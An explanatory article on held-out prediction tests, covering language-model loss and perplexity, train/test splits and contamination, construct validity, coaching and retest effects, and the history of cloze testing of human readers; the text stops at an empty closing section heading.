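# Held-out prediction tests: how they measure abilities they do not teach, and what they show about language models

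## What is a held-out prediction test, and what is it meant to reveal?

A held-out prediction test scores how well a person or machine predicts a hidden part of a text or dataset, or future events. A teacher might blank out words in a passage and ask pupils to fill them in. The developers of a language model might keep some documents out of its training, then measure how well it predicts them word by word. What the test-taker must predict is called *held-out data*. The test-taker did not see it in training or study, so a good prediction cannot come from remembering it.

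When a teacher asks pupils to fill in missing words, she already knows the words and uses the pupils' guesses as evidence of whether they can read. Most prediction tests are indirect in this way, and most of their problems arise in inferring an ability from the predictions.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, ran an early version around 1950. He had people guess a text letter by letter and gave them the right letter after each miss. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reproduces a round in which the player got the opening THE at once, missed the first three letters of ROOM, and then got the M. Misses cluster at the beginnings of words and wherever many continuations are possible. Shannon wanted to measure how much information language carries, not how well his players could guess. A reading test instead keeps the passage fixed and compares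 readers. A prediction score depends on both the text and the predictor, so it means very little without another score to compare it to.

### Training task, test task and target ability

Discussions of these tests easily confuse three things. The *training task* is what the learner practised. The *test task* is what the learner has to do in the test. The *target ability* is the skill the examiner wants to infer from the score, and nobody observes it directly.

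For a ten-year-old taking a cloze test (a passage with words removed that the reader must restore), the training, the test task and the target ability are all different. Her training was years of conversation, lessons and books, with no practice at filling blanks. Jurafsky and Martin put the vocabulary of young adult speakers of American English at 30,000 to 100,000 words, which requires learning seven to ten words a day up to the age of 20, and research suggests that most of this growth is a by-product of reading. The test task is filling blanks, and the target ability is reading comprehension. If she had spent the past month practicing filling blanks, that practice could also explain a high score.

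A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. The twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers, for example, comes to 27 tokens. In *pretraining*, the model goes through a large body of text (over 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and predicts each token from those before it. When a prediction falls short, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next more probable. This is Shannon's game with a correction after every prediction. In *post-training*, developers train the model on instructions with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses of which people or other models preferred one, and then reward it for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

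When a pretrained model is scored on new text, the task is still next-token prediction, as it was in training, and only the material has changed. The score therefore directly measures only how well the training carried over to other text. Every further claim, including any about specific abilities, is an inference. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences with the last word missing. Predicting "flowers" in a sentence that names roses, dahlias and peonies takes knowledge of word categories, giving the square root of 4 takes arithmetic, and naming who wrote *A Room of One's Own* takes literary history. Another of their sentences begins "The professor said that" and continues with "he", where a correct prediction may reflect only a learned association between professors and men. An average over such predictions combines all of these, so a good average does not show which abilities produced it.

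Often the test uses a task other than text prediction, such as a multiple-choice exam. Researchers call such a task a *downstream task* when they give it to a trained language model.

| Test-taker | Training task | Test task | Target ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child with a cloze test | Conversation, lessons, reading | Restoring deleted words | Reading comprehension |
| Pretrained model on new text | Next-token prediction | Next-token prediction | Whatever the examiner infers: grammar, factual knowledge, reasoning |
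| Post-trained model on a medical exam | Next-token prediction, then post-training | Choosing a lettered answer | Medical knowledge |

### Loss and perplexity

To mark a child's cloze test, a teacher counts right answers. A language model spreads probability over every possible token, so the scorer can use something finer, namely how much probability the model gave to the token that actually occurred. The *loss* is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$,

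$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^{\text{loss}}.$$

Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. Loss is measured in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms and in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits or, equivalently, $e$ to the power of the loss in nats.

Suppose a text has four words, each a single token, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. The negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 3.32 and 0.32 bits, which add up to 6.64, for an average loss of 1.66 bits per word. Perplexity can be calculated from the product of the probabilities, which is 0.01. The inverse of that is 100, and the fourth root of 100 gives a perplexity of 3.16. The model did roughly as well as if it had been choosing each time among a little more than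 three equally likely words. Half of the total loss comes from the third word, so one badly predicted word can outweigh several well-predicted ones.

Perplexity is only roughly a "number of options", because it can exceed the number of words in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, imagine a language with three words: red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". On a text with no red in it, the second model's perplexity would be 10, because it gives each of the other words a probability of only 0.1. Perplexity therefore depends on both the model and the text, as the result did in Shannon's game.

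Perplexities are also comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, because perplexity is averaged over tokens. If another model split the same four words into eight tokens and gave the whole text the same probability of 0.01, its perplexity would be 1.78 instead of 3.16, even though it predicted the text no better.

A model can lower its perplexity considerably without understanding the text. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models by counting words in 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that used only the frequency of single words had a perplexity of 962. Taking the preceding word into account reduced it to 170, and taking the preceding two reduced it to 109, though that model was only a table of word triples. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) explain in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the difference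 in loss between two models is the number of extra bits per token that the worse one needs to encode the text. They add that the capabilities people care about may not be the same as the ability to predict a corpus.

### Three ways of holding material out

According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), a model that looks up sums in a giant stored table does not count as being able to add, because the table is useless for a sum that is not in it. If a test includes only sums from the table, the model will score the same as one that actually adds. Held-out sums can distinguish the two, but how well they do so depends on how the tester chooses which sums to hold out.

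The examiner usually chooses the held-out items at random, by shuffling a collection, setting part of it aside, and training the model on the rest. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers on how language-processing systems cope with new data, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) write that for decades researchers commonly required only that the training and test data differ, and used a random split to meet that requirement. If no copies end up in both parts, a random split rules out the possibility that the model merely stored the test items. The examiner must also test sparingly. Developers who run the test after every change end up fitting the model to it, so they normally keep a separate development set for everyday checks. A random split cannot rule out a shortcut that works throughout the source, because both parts share the source's quirks.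 For example, a random split of sums may put 12 + 7 in the test set and 7 + 12 in the training set, so a model can get the hidden sum right with a table of stored answers and a rule for swapping the numbers.

Scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. But Hupkes and colleagues cite many studies in which models with top scores on random splits relied on crude rules of thumb, had memorised material, or did worse when the genre or topic changed.

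Holding out by structure means hiding a kind of combination while leaving its parts in the training data. In SCAN, a small artificial language of commands that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, the training data may include "jump" alone and "walk twice", and the model then has to interpret "jump twice". Hupkes and colleagues cite that work among the studies showing that a model can score highly on a random split and still fail to generalise. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) applies cruder versions of this method to ordinary text. One split puts the longest sentences, about a tenth of the data, into the test set, and another uses an approximate search to make the test set as different as possible from the training set.

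Success on a structural split rules out recall of whole combinations. It does not show that the model could handle other recombinations the examiner did not think to test, and a failure can have mundane causes, such as trouble with length. In practice, an examiner can seldom be sure that a combination is new to a model trained on much of the public web.

The remaining method is to hold out by time, using text or events from after the training data ended. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* does this for three dated collections, keeping the most recent items as a fresh sample. If the test concerns a future event, nobody, including the examiner, knew the answer when training ended. This is the best protection against *contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data, if the cut-off date is correct and the model cannot look things up during the test.

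But text written after a model was trained can still closely resemble its training data. New articles quote old ones, events next month will mostly resemble those of this month, and a later date doesn't make an arithmetic problem harder. A wrong prediction doesn't necessarily show that the model lacks an ability either, since the word it missed may be the name of a minister who took office last week. Once the examiner publishes the questions and answers, they can also enter the next model's training data, so the late date no longer protects the test.

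### Competence and performance

Even with a perfectly clean split, a test records only what the test-taker did on one occasion. Researchers still use the distinction that Chomsky drew in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and *performance*, the use of language in concrete situations, with its false starts, lapses of attention and limits of memory. One of his examples is a sentence whose subject is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". On Chomsky's account, the rules of English build this sentence just as they build easier ones, and readers stumble over it because of the limits of memory. Linguists can observe only performance and must infer competence from it, and Chomsky noted that a child learning the language has the same problem.

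The text that language models train on is itself a record of human performance. To reach the lowest possible loss on transcribed speech, a model would have to predict the false starts as well as the grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore treats every sufficiently trained language model as a model of performance. It regards whether any of them is also a model of competence as a harder question, because the answer depends on disputed assumptions in linguistics.

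Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction between performance and competence so that it does not presuppose a human kind of knowledge. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite knowing the subject because of panic. Language models can also perform badly on tasks they have the competence to do. When a user told an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a plausible continuation of a list of such instructions, and it is not evidence about what the model had learned of the moon landing.

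Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that repeats its internal computation as many times as the experimenter chooses before making a prediction. One missing-word item describes someone who makes lamps out of glow sticks in mason jars and has to get larger jars because the [blank] were too big. After a few repetitions, the model gives the higher probability to "jars", which is wrong, but after more repetitions it gives the higher probability to "glow sticks". Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the early failure came from a limit on computation and did not show that the model was unable to solve the problem.

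A generous enough examiner could excuse any failure by saying that conditions were not ideal. The proposed answer is to ask where the failure originates. If it comes from parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds, it does not count against the competence. This criterion is reasonable, but applying it requires examining the model's internal workings, not just its score.

A tester who can't see inside a model can still vary the test items. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing the fixed test set with a generator that produces many instances of one type of problem, along with rewordings that leave the answer unchanged. The model would have to answer all of them correctly, which the paper presents as a necessary condition for the competence. A model that meets this condition may still lack the ability, but meeting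 it rules out many simpler explanations for the model's correct answers.

Psychologists call a property like this, which they infer from scores because they cannot observe it, a *construct*. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on measuring AI systems, separates two steps in concluding from 430 correct answers out of 500 that a model has "strong reasoning ability". The first is to infer from these 500 items how the model would do on more items of the same kind, and the second is to infer the ability from performance on items of that kind. A larger test makes only the first step safer. The chapter gives the example of a coding test whose rankings barely change between runs, but whose items come from a tutorial website that was in the best-scoring models' training data. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the target ability.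 It is a property of the interpretation, not of the test alone, so the same set of missing words might be a valid measure of vocabulary but not of reasoning.

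## How can a test measure a skill that taking it does not teach?

A ten-minute vocabulary test gives a teacher a fair idea of which pupils read well. Say she picks 40 words at random from a dictionary of 60,000 and asks for their meanings. A pupil who can define 20 of them probably knows about half the dictionary, or 30,000 words, and will have less trouble with a newspaper than a classmate who knows 10,000. The test samples words that both pupils learned over years, mostly by reading, and taking it does not make either of them a better reader.

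Now suppose the list leaks, and the pupil memorises the 20 words she would have missed. Her score doubles. By the same reasoning as before, it implies a vocabulary of 60,000 words, but she knows only 30,020. The 20 extra words have barely improved her reading, so the score is no longer good evidence of her reading ability, even though the words on the test are the same.

### Differences that cause differences

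*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Pupils who know more words can define more of the words on the test. The definition does not require scores to affect the attribute, so a test can measure a skill without teaching it. Learning another 10,000 words would raise a pupil's score, but raising her score by other means would not teach her those words. The leak spoils the test because differences in score then also depend on who saw the list.

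This is stricter than asking whether the score correlates with the ability. Height and weight correlate strongly among adults, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. The vocabulary test measures vocabulary, and whether it also measures reading ability depends on why the two are correlated. If good readers learn more new words from each book, differences in reading ability cause differences in score, though slowly. If both come from growing up in a house full of books, the score predicts reading ability without measuring it. A teacher can use the score to decide which pupils need help in either case. But the cause matters when she decides what help to give, because drilling word lists may do little for pupils who mainly lack books.

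The Stanford textbook chapter on validity treats validity as a property of an interpretation, whereas Borsboom and colleagues treat it as a property of the test. The two views are compatible if the causal claim is what the examiner needs evidence for. The causes of the scores can also change while the test stays the same, as they did when the list leaked. In *Rethinking psychological measurement*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues also define validity causally, and they distinguish a test's "validity potential" from its "realised validity". Some such distinction seems necessary here.

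Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that the causal definition is too strict for language models. The definition requires the ability to exist, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who examine models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or recalling where Paris is. A defender of the causal definition could reply that without such an attribute there is nothing to measure, and that people should stop talking about models' abilities. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because talking about abilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

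Freiesleben prefers an alternative that goes back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who in 1955 defined a construct by its place in a network of relations to other constructs and to observable results. On this view, "reasoning" means whatever relates to memory, sequence puzzles and syllogisms as a good theory of reasoning predicts. This avoids the question of whether the construct exists, but it leads to much the same judgement about the leaked list. The pupil's vocabulary score has risen while her comprehension, spelling and essay marks have not changed, so the score no longer relates to them as a measure of vocabulary should. The discussion below uses the causal account because it is easier to put into numbers.

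### A model of the score

Suppose that each person's score is the sum of a target ability, a format skill and an error:

$$S = A + F + E.$$

For the vocabulary test, $A$ is knowledge of words in general. $F$ covers anything else that lastingly helps with this test, such as a knack for writing definitions that the marker accepts or knowing the list in advance. $E$ is luck on the day. What matters is how much each of these varies between people, which statisticians measure by the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. Let the variances be 1 for ability, 0.2 for format skill and 0.3 for error, and let the three vary independently of one another. The variance of the score is then their sum, 1.5. The score and the ability vary together only through $A$, so their covariance is 1, and the correlation between them is

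$$\rho(S,A) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(S)\,\mathrm{Var}(A)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.5 \times 1}} \approx 0.82.$$

Differences in ability account for two thirds of the variance in scores. Nothing in the calculation says whether the test taught anyone anything.

Then some pupils get intensive coaching in the format, some get a little and the rest get none. Nobody's ability changes, but the variance of format skill rises from 0.2 to 1.5. This raises the variance of the score to 2.8 and lowers its correlation with ability to $1/\sqrt{2.8}$, or 0.60, so ability accounts for only 36% of the variance in scores.

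Giving the test twice would not reveal the problem. Format skill persists from one sitting to the next, as ability does, and only the error changes. The correlation between two sittings is therefore the share of the variance that comes from ability and format skill together. The coaching raises it from 1.2/1.5, or 0.80, to 2.5/2.8, or 0.89, even though the scores have become less informative about the ability.

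If coaching adds the same amount to every score in a group, the variances do not change. The correlation within the group stays at 0.82, and the ranking stays the same. However, comparisons with an uncoached group will be wrong. If the coaching adds 1 point, which is one standard deviation of ability (the square root of its variance), a randomly chosen member of the coached group will outscore a randomly chosen member of an equally able uncoached group about 72% of the time, instead of half the time.

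| Situation | Variance of ability | Variance of format skill | Variance of error | Correlation of score with ability | Correlation between two sittings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coaching | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Uneven coaching | 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Same gain for everyone | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Format skill brought to one level | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| No coaching, people of similar ability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

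Coaching can improve a test. If some pupils have never seen this kind of question and a practice session brings everyone to the same level of format skill, format skill no longer adds variance to the scores, and their correlation with ability rises to 0.88. This is a good reason for examiners to publish sample questions.

The model's weakest assumption is that format skill is unrelated to ability. If stronger pupils get more of the coaching, so that ability and format skill correlate at 0.5, the score correlates with ability at 0.80, almost as before. It still ranks pupils well but exaggerates the gaps between them. If coaching goes mainly to weaker pupils and ability and format skill correlate at −0.5, the score's correlation with ability drops to 0.31.

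### What the inference needs

Anyone who infers an ability from a test score assumes that test-takers use that ability when they answer. In a vocabulary test, if the right definition were always the longest of four options, pupils could choose it without knowing the word. Their scores would then depend little on their vocabulary, however carefully the examiner had chosen the words.

Format skill must also vary little, relative to ability, among the people the examiner is comparing. A test that separates good readers from poor ones may therefore be almost useless for ranking the good ones, who differ less in ability. In the last row of the table, nobody has been coached, but the test-takers are similar in ability, as applicants to a selective university might be. Format skill and luck vary as much as before, so they now account for most of the differences in score, and the correlation between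 score and ability is only 0.53.

The items must also be a representative sample of the domain. Forty words chosen at random can represent a dictionary of 60,000 because the pupil's chance of knowing each one equals the share of the dictionary she knows. Forty sailing terms would favour the children of sailors. If she memorises a leaked list of the test words, even a random sample stops being representative, because she is more likely to know those words than other words in the dictionary.

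### How much coaching raises people's scores

Briggs, in *Meta-Analysis*, defines coaching as systematic test preparation for a student or group of students. Hao, Baird and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests*, pooled 28 studies that compared students who prepared for a test with similar students who did not, or who took ordinary lessons. Most of the studies concerned American college admission tests, such as the SAT and ACT, or tests of English as a foreign language. Preparation raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). With a gain of that size, a prepared student would outscore an unprepared one of equal ability about 57% of the time. The effect varied widely between programmes, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.37. This is larger than the average effect, so some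 programmes probably made no difference or lowered scores.

Programmes that taught general knowledge or skills had no detectable effect on scores (−0.04). Those that taught the subject of the test without drilling for it raised scores by 0.33, and those that drilled test content and format raised them by 0.32. Programmes that taught test-taking skills, such as eliminating wrong answers and managing time, raised scores by 0.35, compared with 0.05 for the rest. We would expect this if coaching mostly raised format skill. But students who spend weeks on the algebra or grammar that a test covers may also learn some of it, which would be a real gain in part of the target ability.

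Giving the prepared students a different test of the same ability would help separate these explanations, but only four of the 28 studies did this. In one, students who had prepared for IELTS, an English test that many universities require of foreign applicants, took the Oxford placement test, which also measures English. Another coached students in SAT writing and then had them write personal statements or letters of complaint. The average gain on the other tests was 0.06, with a standard error of 0.08. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it is also compatible with a gain of about 0.2, which would be most of the gain on the test they had prepared for. The evidence favours the view that coached students learn something narrow, but four studies are too few to settle the question.

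Hao and colleagues also review older work, which suggests that the SAT is harder to coach for than many people assume. A 1990 synthesis put the gains from coaching at 0.09 standard deviations for the verbal part and 0.16 for mathematics. A later review of ten experiments found gains of about 24 and 33 points, on scales that go up to 800. A 1983 review of 30 studies found the largest effect, 0.66, for training in broad cognitive skills, but that figure came from a single study, and the new analysis does not support it.

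People's scores also rise when they take a test again. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of cognitive ability tests, with 134,436 participants, and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the original distribution to about the 60th percentile. The gain was larger when people also had coaching and when the second test was identical to the first. In *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting* (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002), 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs improved from the first sitting to the second and again from the second to the third, on identical tests. Some of that rise may be regression to the mean, since people who retake a selection test have often scored below their usual level the first time. Because the gain depends so much on seeing the same questions again,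 it is poor evidence that taking a reasoning test makes people better at reasoning.

Gains of this size from ordinary coaching barely change the overall ranking of test-takers. In the model above, if half the test-takers get coaching worth 0.26 standard deviations of the score and the other half get none, the correlation between score and ability falls from 0.82 to 0.81. The variance of 1.5 in the example represents something much more drastic, such as a leaked list. For applicants just below a cut-off, though, a quarter of a standard deviation can decide the outcome. Brookings' *Exam ready* describes the worry that test preparation favours students with access to good courses and makes scores less useful for predicting success in college. It adds that reliable research on who prepares, and whether preparation works, is limited and outdated.

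### When a measure becomes a target

Coaching experiments assign people a fixed amount of preparation. Outside experiments, people decide how much to prepare by how much the score matters to them, and they look for the easiest way to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in 1975, when he wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

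The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more a social statistic influences decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. He thought achievement tests, for example, could be valuable indicators of what a school had taught when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost that value when scores became the goal of teaching.

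In the model, Goodhart's observation is that the correlation between $S$ and $A$ falls when people find different ways of raising $F$. Campbell's is that $A$ itself may also fall. A school that spends the spring term on past papers has less time for books, so its scores can rise while its pupils' reading gets worse. If every pupil's reading declined by about the same amount, the loss would not show up as a fall in the correlation.

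Both observations describe tendencies, and how strong they are depends on the test. If the teacher draws 40 fresh words from the whole dictionary each time and keeps them secret until the test begins, an ambitious pupil can do little except learn a great many words, so the pressure to score well builds the ability itself. The damage comes when skill with the format is easier to acquire than the target ability. The coaching studies provide little direct evidence about this. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference between high-stakes and low-stakes tests in how much preparation raised scores, but they note that participants had to prepare either way. High stakes presumably work by making people prepare more, and the experiments fixed that in advance. Developers who tune language models to well-known tests face the same pressure.

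### When taking a test does teach

Taking a test can help people remember what they studied, which is a well-established exception to the idea that tests only sample what people already know. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read short passages on subjects such as sea otters. The students then either reread a passage or wrote down everything they could remember of it, without looking at it or getting feedback. Rereading led to better recall on a final test five minutes later (81% of the ideas against 75%), but the practice test led to better recall after two days (68% against 54%) and after a week (56% against 42%).

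In a second experiment, some students studied a passage in four periods, while others studied it in one and then recalled it three times. A week later, the students who had only studied remembered 40% of it, and the others, who had spent far less time with the text, remembered 61%. Psychologists call this use of recall *retrieval practice*. Here the testing itself raised the later score, so taking a test can teach.

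Taking a test teaches the material that students recall. The experiments showed that the students remembered the contents of a passage on sea otters for longer, but did not show that they became better at understanding passages. Practice with the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, even though the final test also asked for written recall. In *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, Steven Pan and Timothy Rickard (2018) pooled 122 experiments and found that the benefit carries over well to other question formats and to questions that ask people to apply what they recalled. The carry-over was among the weakest for material that people had studied but not been asked to recall.

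Retrieval practice therefore doesn't prevent a vocabulary test from working as a measure. A pupil who defines 20 words correctly will remember those words better next month, but their knowledge of the other 29,980 will hardly change. The teacher should still choose new words for next month's test. Language models are simpler to retest, because developers normally score them without adjusting their internal numbers, so they keep nothing from the test unless somebody trains them on the items afterwards.

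The exception matters when the items make up the entire domain. The multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has 144 entries, and a teacher can ask for all of them. Teaching to this test does no harm, because a pupil who memorises the answers has learned what the test is meant to measure. Reading has no such list, so the teacher has to infer the ability from a sample.

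## What do missing-word tests show about human readers?

In 1897 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus removed words and syllables from passages, asked people to restore them, and treated their success as a measure of intellectual ability. Špetla and Foltýnek (2026) explain in *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* that his completion test showed how long each missing piece was, and that the examiner could read the whole passage aloud beforehand. Someone who had heard the passage could fill a gap from memory, so their score also depended on listening and recall.

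*Cloze Procedure* (Taylor, 1953) introduced the version of the test that researchers still use. Wilson Taylor, who studied mass communication, wanted to measure texts rather than people. The readability formulas of the time estimated how hard a text was by counting features such as short sentences and familiar words. *The Cloze Procedure as a Testing and Teaching Device* (Gibbs, 1976), a master's thesis reviewing the early research, points out that such formulas ignore what the reader already knows and cannot detect nonsense made of common words. Taylor instead removed words from a passage and counted how many readers could put back. He coined "cloze" from "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for people's tendency to see a broken circle as whole. His cloze scores ranked three passages in the same order as two of the formulas did, whichever way he chose the words to remove.

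Taylor expected this to work because language is repetitive and partly predictable. In his example "A man is coming this way now", three words show that there is only one man, so a reader who missed one of them could infer it from the others. "Please pass the" is followed by "salt" far more often than by "blowtorch". People learn such patterns over years of using language, and they predict a text well when its writer's habits resemble their own. On Taylor's account, a cloze score measures this resemblance.

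### Every nth word and exact answers

Researchers usually take a passage of about 300 words, leave the first and last sentences whole, and replace every fifth, seventh or twelfth word in between with a blank of fixed length. Some words are easier to restore than others, but Taylor argued that if enough words are deleted at random, they will include each kind of word in proportion to how often it occurs in the text, just as 40 words drawn at random can represent a dictionary. Deleting every fifth word comes close to a random draw and requires no judgement.

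In 1957 Taylor tested whether choosing which words to remove would work better. One form of his test removed words regardless of class, an "easy" form removed only words such as articles, pronouns and conjunctions, and a "hard" form removed only nouns, verbs and adverbs. The first form did at least as well as the hard one for every purpose except measuring what readers already knew about a technical subject. Researchers seldom remove more than one word in five, because when fewer than four words separate two blanks, a reader's chance of filling one correctly starts to depend on whether she filled the other.

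Taylor gave credit only for the word the author had used, though he accepted careless misspellings of it. Marking synonyms takes time, and markers disagree about them. In 1965, John Bormuth sorted readers' answers into seven categories, including exact words, synonyms and unrelated words that fitted the grammar. He found that counting only exact, grammatically correct words gave the most valid measure of differences in reading ability. Other studies found that accepting synonyms slightly raised the correlation with comprehension tests. Bormuth attributed the increase to a wider spread of scores, which an examiner can get more easily by adding a few blanks.

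Suppose a test removes every sixth word after the opening sentence:

> Nora's brother had lent her his trumpet for the summer. She ____ every evening, and the neighbours ____. In September she thanked him ____ the loan and gave the ____ back.

The missing words are "practised", "complained", "for" and "trumpet". Anyone who knows English can get "for" from the words around it alone. For the last blank, the neighbouring words suggest "money", since people pay back loans, and only the opening sentence shows that the answer is "trumpet". A reader who writes "played", "objected", "for" and "trumpet" has understood everything, but exact scoring gives her two out of four. So even good readers get low exact scores, and a teacher cannot interpret 50% as she would on an ordinary test.

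If the count had begun one word later, the blanks would have fallen on "every", "In", "the" and "back". The test would have been easier, and none of its answers would have depended on the opening sentence. In 1964 Bormuth used longer passages, making five tests of 50 blanks from each of 20 passages and starting the count one word later each time. For more than half of the passages, the five tests differed significantly in difficulty. Fifty blanks also give only a rough estimate of one reader's ability. Someone who could restore 40% of all the words in a long text would score between about 26% and 54% on 95% of random samples of 50 blanks.

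### Do the scores track comprehension?

Taylor soon began to use cloze to measure readers. He gave 48 trainees at an Air Force base in New York two cloze tests and two comprehension tests, and compared the results with their scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which he used as a measure of general intelligence. Chance alone would produce correlations as large as any of those he found less than once in a thousand times, which with 48 people means they were all about 0.46 or more. Cloze scores predicted comprehension scores, but they also correlated with the intelligence test, so this study can't show how much of a cloze score reflects reading in particular.

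Teachers also needed to know what a given cloze score meant. By a convention from the reading specialist Emmett Betts, a text is suitable for lessons if the pupil can answer at least 75% of the comprehension questions on it, and for independent study if the pupil can answer more than 90%. Bormuth worked out which cloze scores correspond to these levels on multiple-choice tests, and Earl Rankin and Joseph Culhane repeated the comparison.

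| Multiple-choice comprehension score | Equivalent cloze score, Bormuth 1967 | Bormuth 1968 | Rankin and Culhane 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 38% | 44% | 41% |
| 90% | 50% | 57% | 61% |

A pupil who misses more than half of the blanks may therefore understand a text well enough to learn from it in class. The three conversions roughly agree on the lower threshold but differ by up to 11 points on the upper one. A pupil with a cloze score of 55% could study the text alone according to Bormuth's earlier figures, but not according to Rankin and Culhane's. The table shows which scores on the two kinds of test tend to go together, but not whether the tests draw on the same skills.

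A 1957 study by Jenkinson gives better evidence on that point. Jenkinson interviewed students with very high and very low cloze scores while they filled in another test and explained their choices. The high scorers were better at many important reading skills. Rankin found that cloze scores agreed more closely with an objective test on the same text than with a general reading test, as we would expect if cloze measures how well someone understood that particular text. But Geyer and Carey reported in 1972 that standardised reading tests were significantly better than cloze tests at predicting how well high-school students would understand social studies materials.

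The choice of words to remove also affects how strongly scores correlate with other tests. In Schneyer's 1965 study of sixth-graders, scores on passages with every tenth word missing correlated with a language-based intelligence test at 0.63. When he removed only nouns and verbs, the correlation was 0.42. Rankin thought that removing nouns and verbs mainly tests whether readers grasp facts, while removing all kinds of words tests whether they grasp relations between ideas. In a 1971 review of the field, Eugene Jongsma found the evidence for this distinction less convincing than many researchers did.

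People taking a cloze test normally have not read the passage before, so the missing words are held-out data. But Taylor found slightly higher correlations with comprehension tests when people had read the complete passage first. Bormuth again attributed the difference to a wider spread of scores, and considered the test about equally valid with or without prior reading. Reading the passage first need not spoil a cloze test as a leaked word list spoils a vocabulary test, because few people can memorise a whole passage from one reading, and those who understood it will remember more of it.

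The more experience learners have of a foreign language, the better they can predict what comes next. In 1973 Stubbs and Tucker added a cloze test to the English entrance examination of the American University of Beirut. Its scores correlated significantly with scores on the whole examination and on each of its parts. Other researchers found similar relations between cloze scores and language proficiency tests, and some entrance examinations still include cloze tests.

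### How consistent are the scores?

In *A Meta-Analysis of Second Language Cloze Testing Research*, Watanabe and Koyama (2008) combined 33 studies of adults learning English. They looked at *reliability*, which measures how consistent a test's scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of their figures describe how well the items within one test agree with each other. Earlier literature reported values from 0.31 to 0.95, and the 223 estimates that Watanabe and Koyama collected ranged from 0.14 to 0.99. Low reliability limits validity because, in standard test theory, a score's correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. That limit is about 0.97 for a reliability of 0.95, but only 0.56 for a reliability of 0.31.

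Some of this variation comes from the scoring. Reliability averaged 0.64 when markers accepted only the exact word and 0.74 when they accepted any suitable word. These averages come from different collections of tests, but when Watanabe and Koyama compared 38 tests marked both ways, accepting suitable words still raised reliability by 0.07 on average. In one test with 30 blanks, it rose from 0.15 to 0.58. Bormuth's preference for exact scoring with native speakers therefore does not automatically apply to learners. Exact scoring gives no credit to a learner who writes "played" where the author wrote "practised", even though her answer shows that she knows some English. Accepting other words does not necessarily favour weak learners, though. According to Špetla and Foltýnek, O'Toole and King found in 2011 that it favoured the most able students, who had more alternatives to choose from.

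The interval between blanks also seems to matter, though this comparison is less convincing. Tests with every seventh word missing had an average reliability of 0.80, against 0.63 for every twelfth word. But 50 of the 54 twelfth-word tests came from a single study of Japanese students, so the passages or the students could explain the difference. Even among the twelfth-word tests, reliability ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. These figures support the language-testing researcher Charles Alderson, who concluded in 1979 that following the cloze procedure does not guarantee a valid test and that examiners must validate each test separately. Even a highly reliable test may not be valid, as the example of the coached pupils showed.

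### Are the neighbouring words enough?

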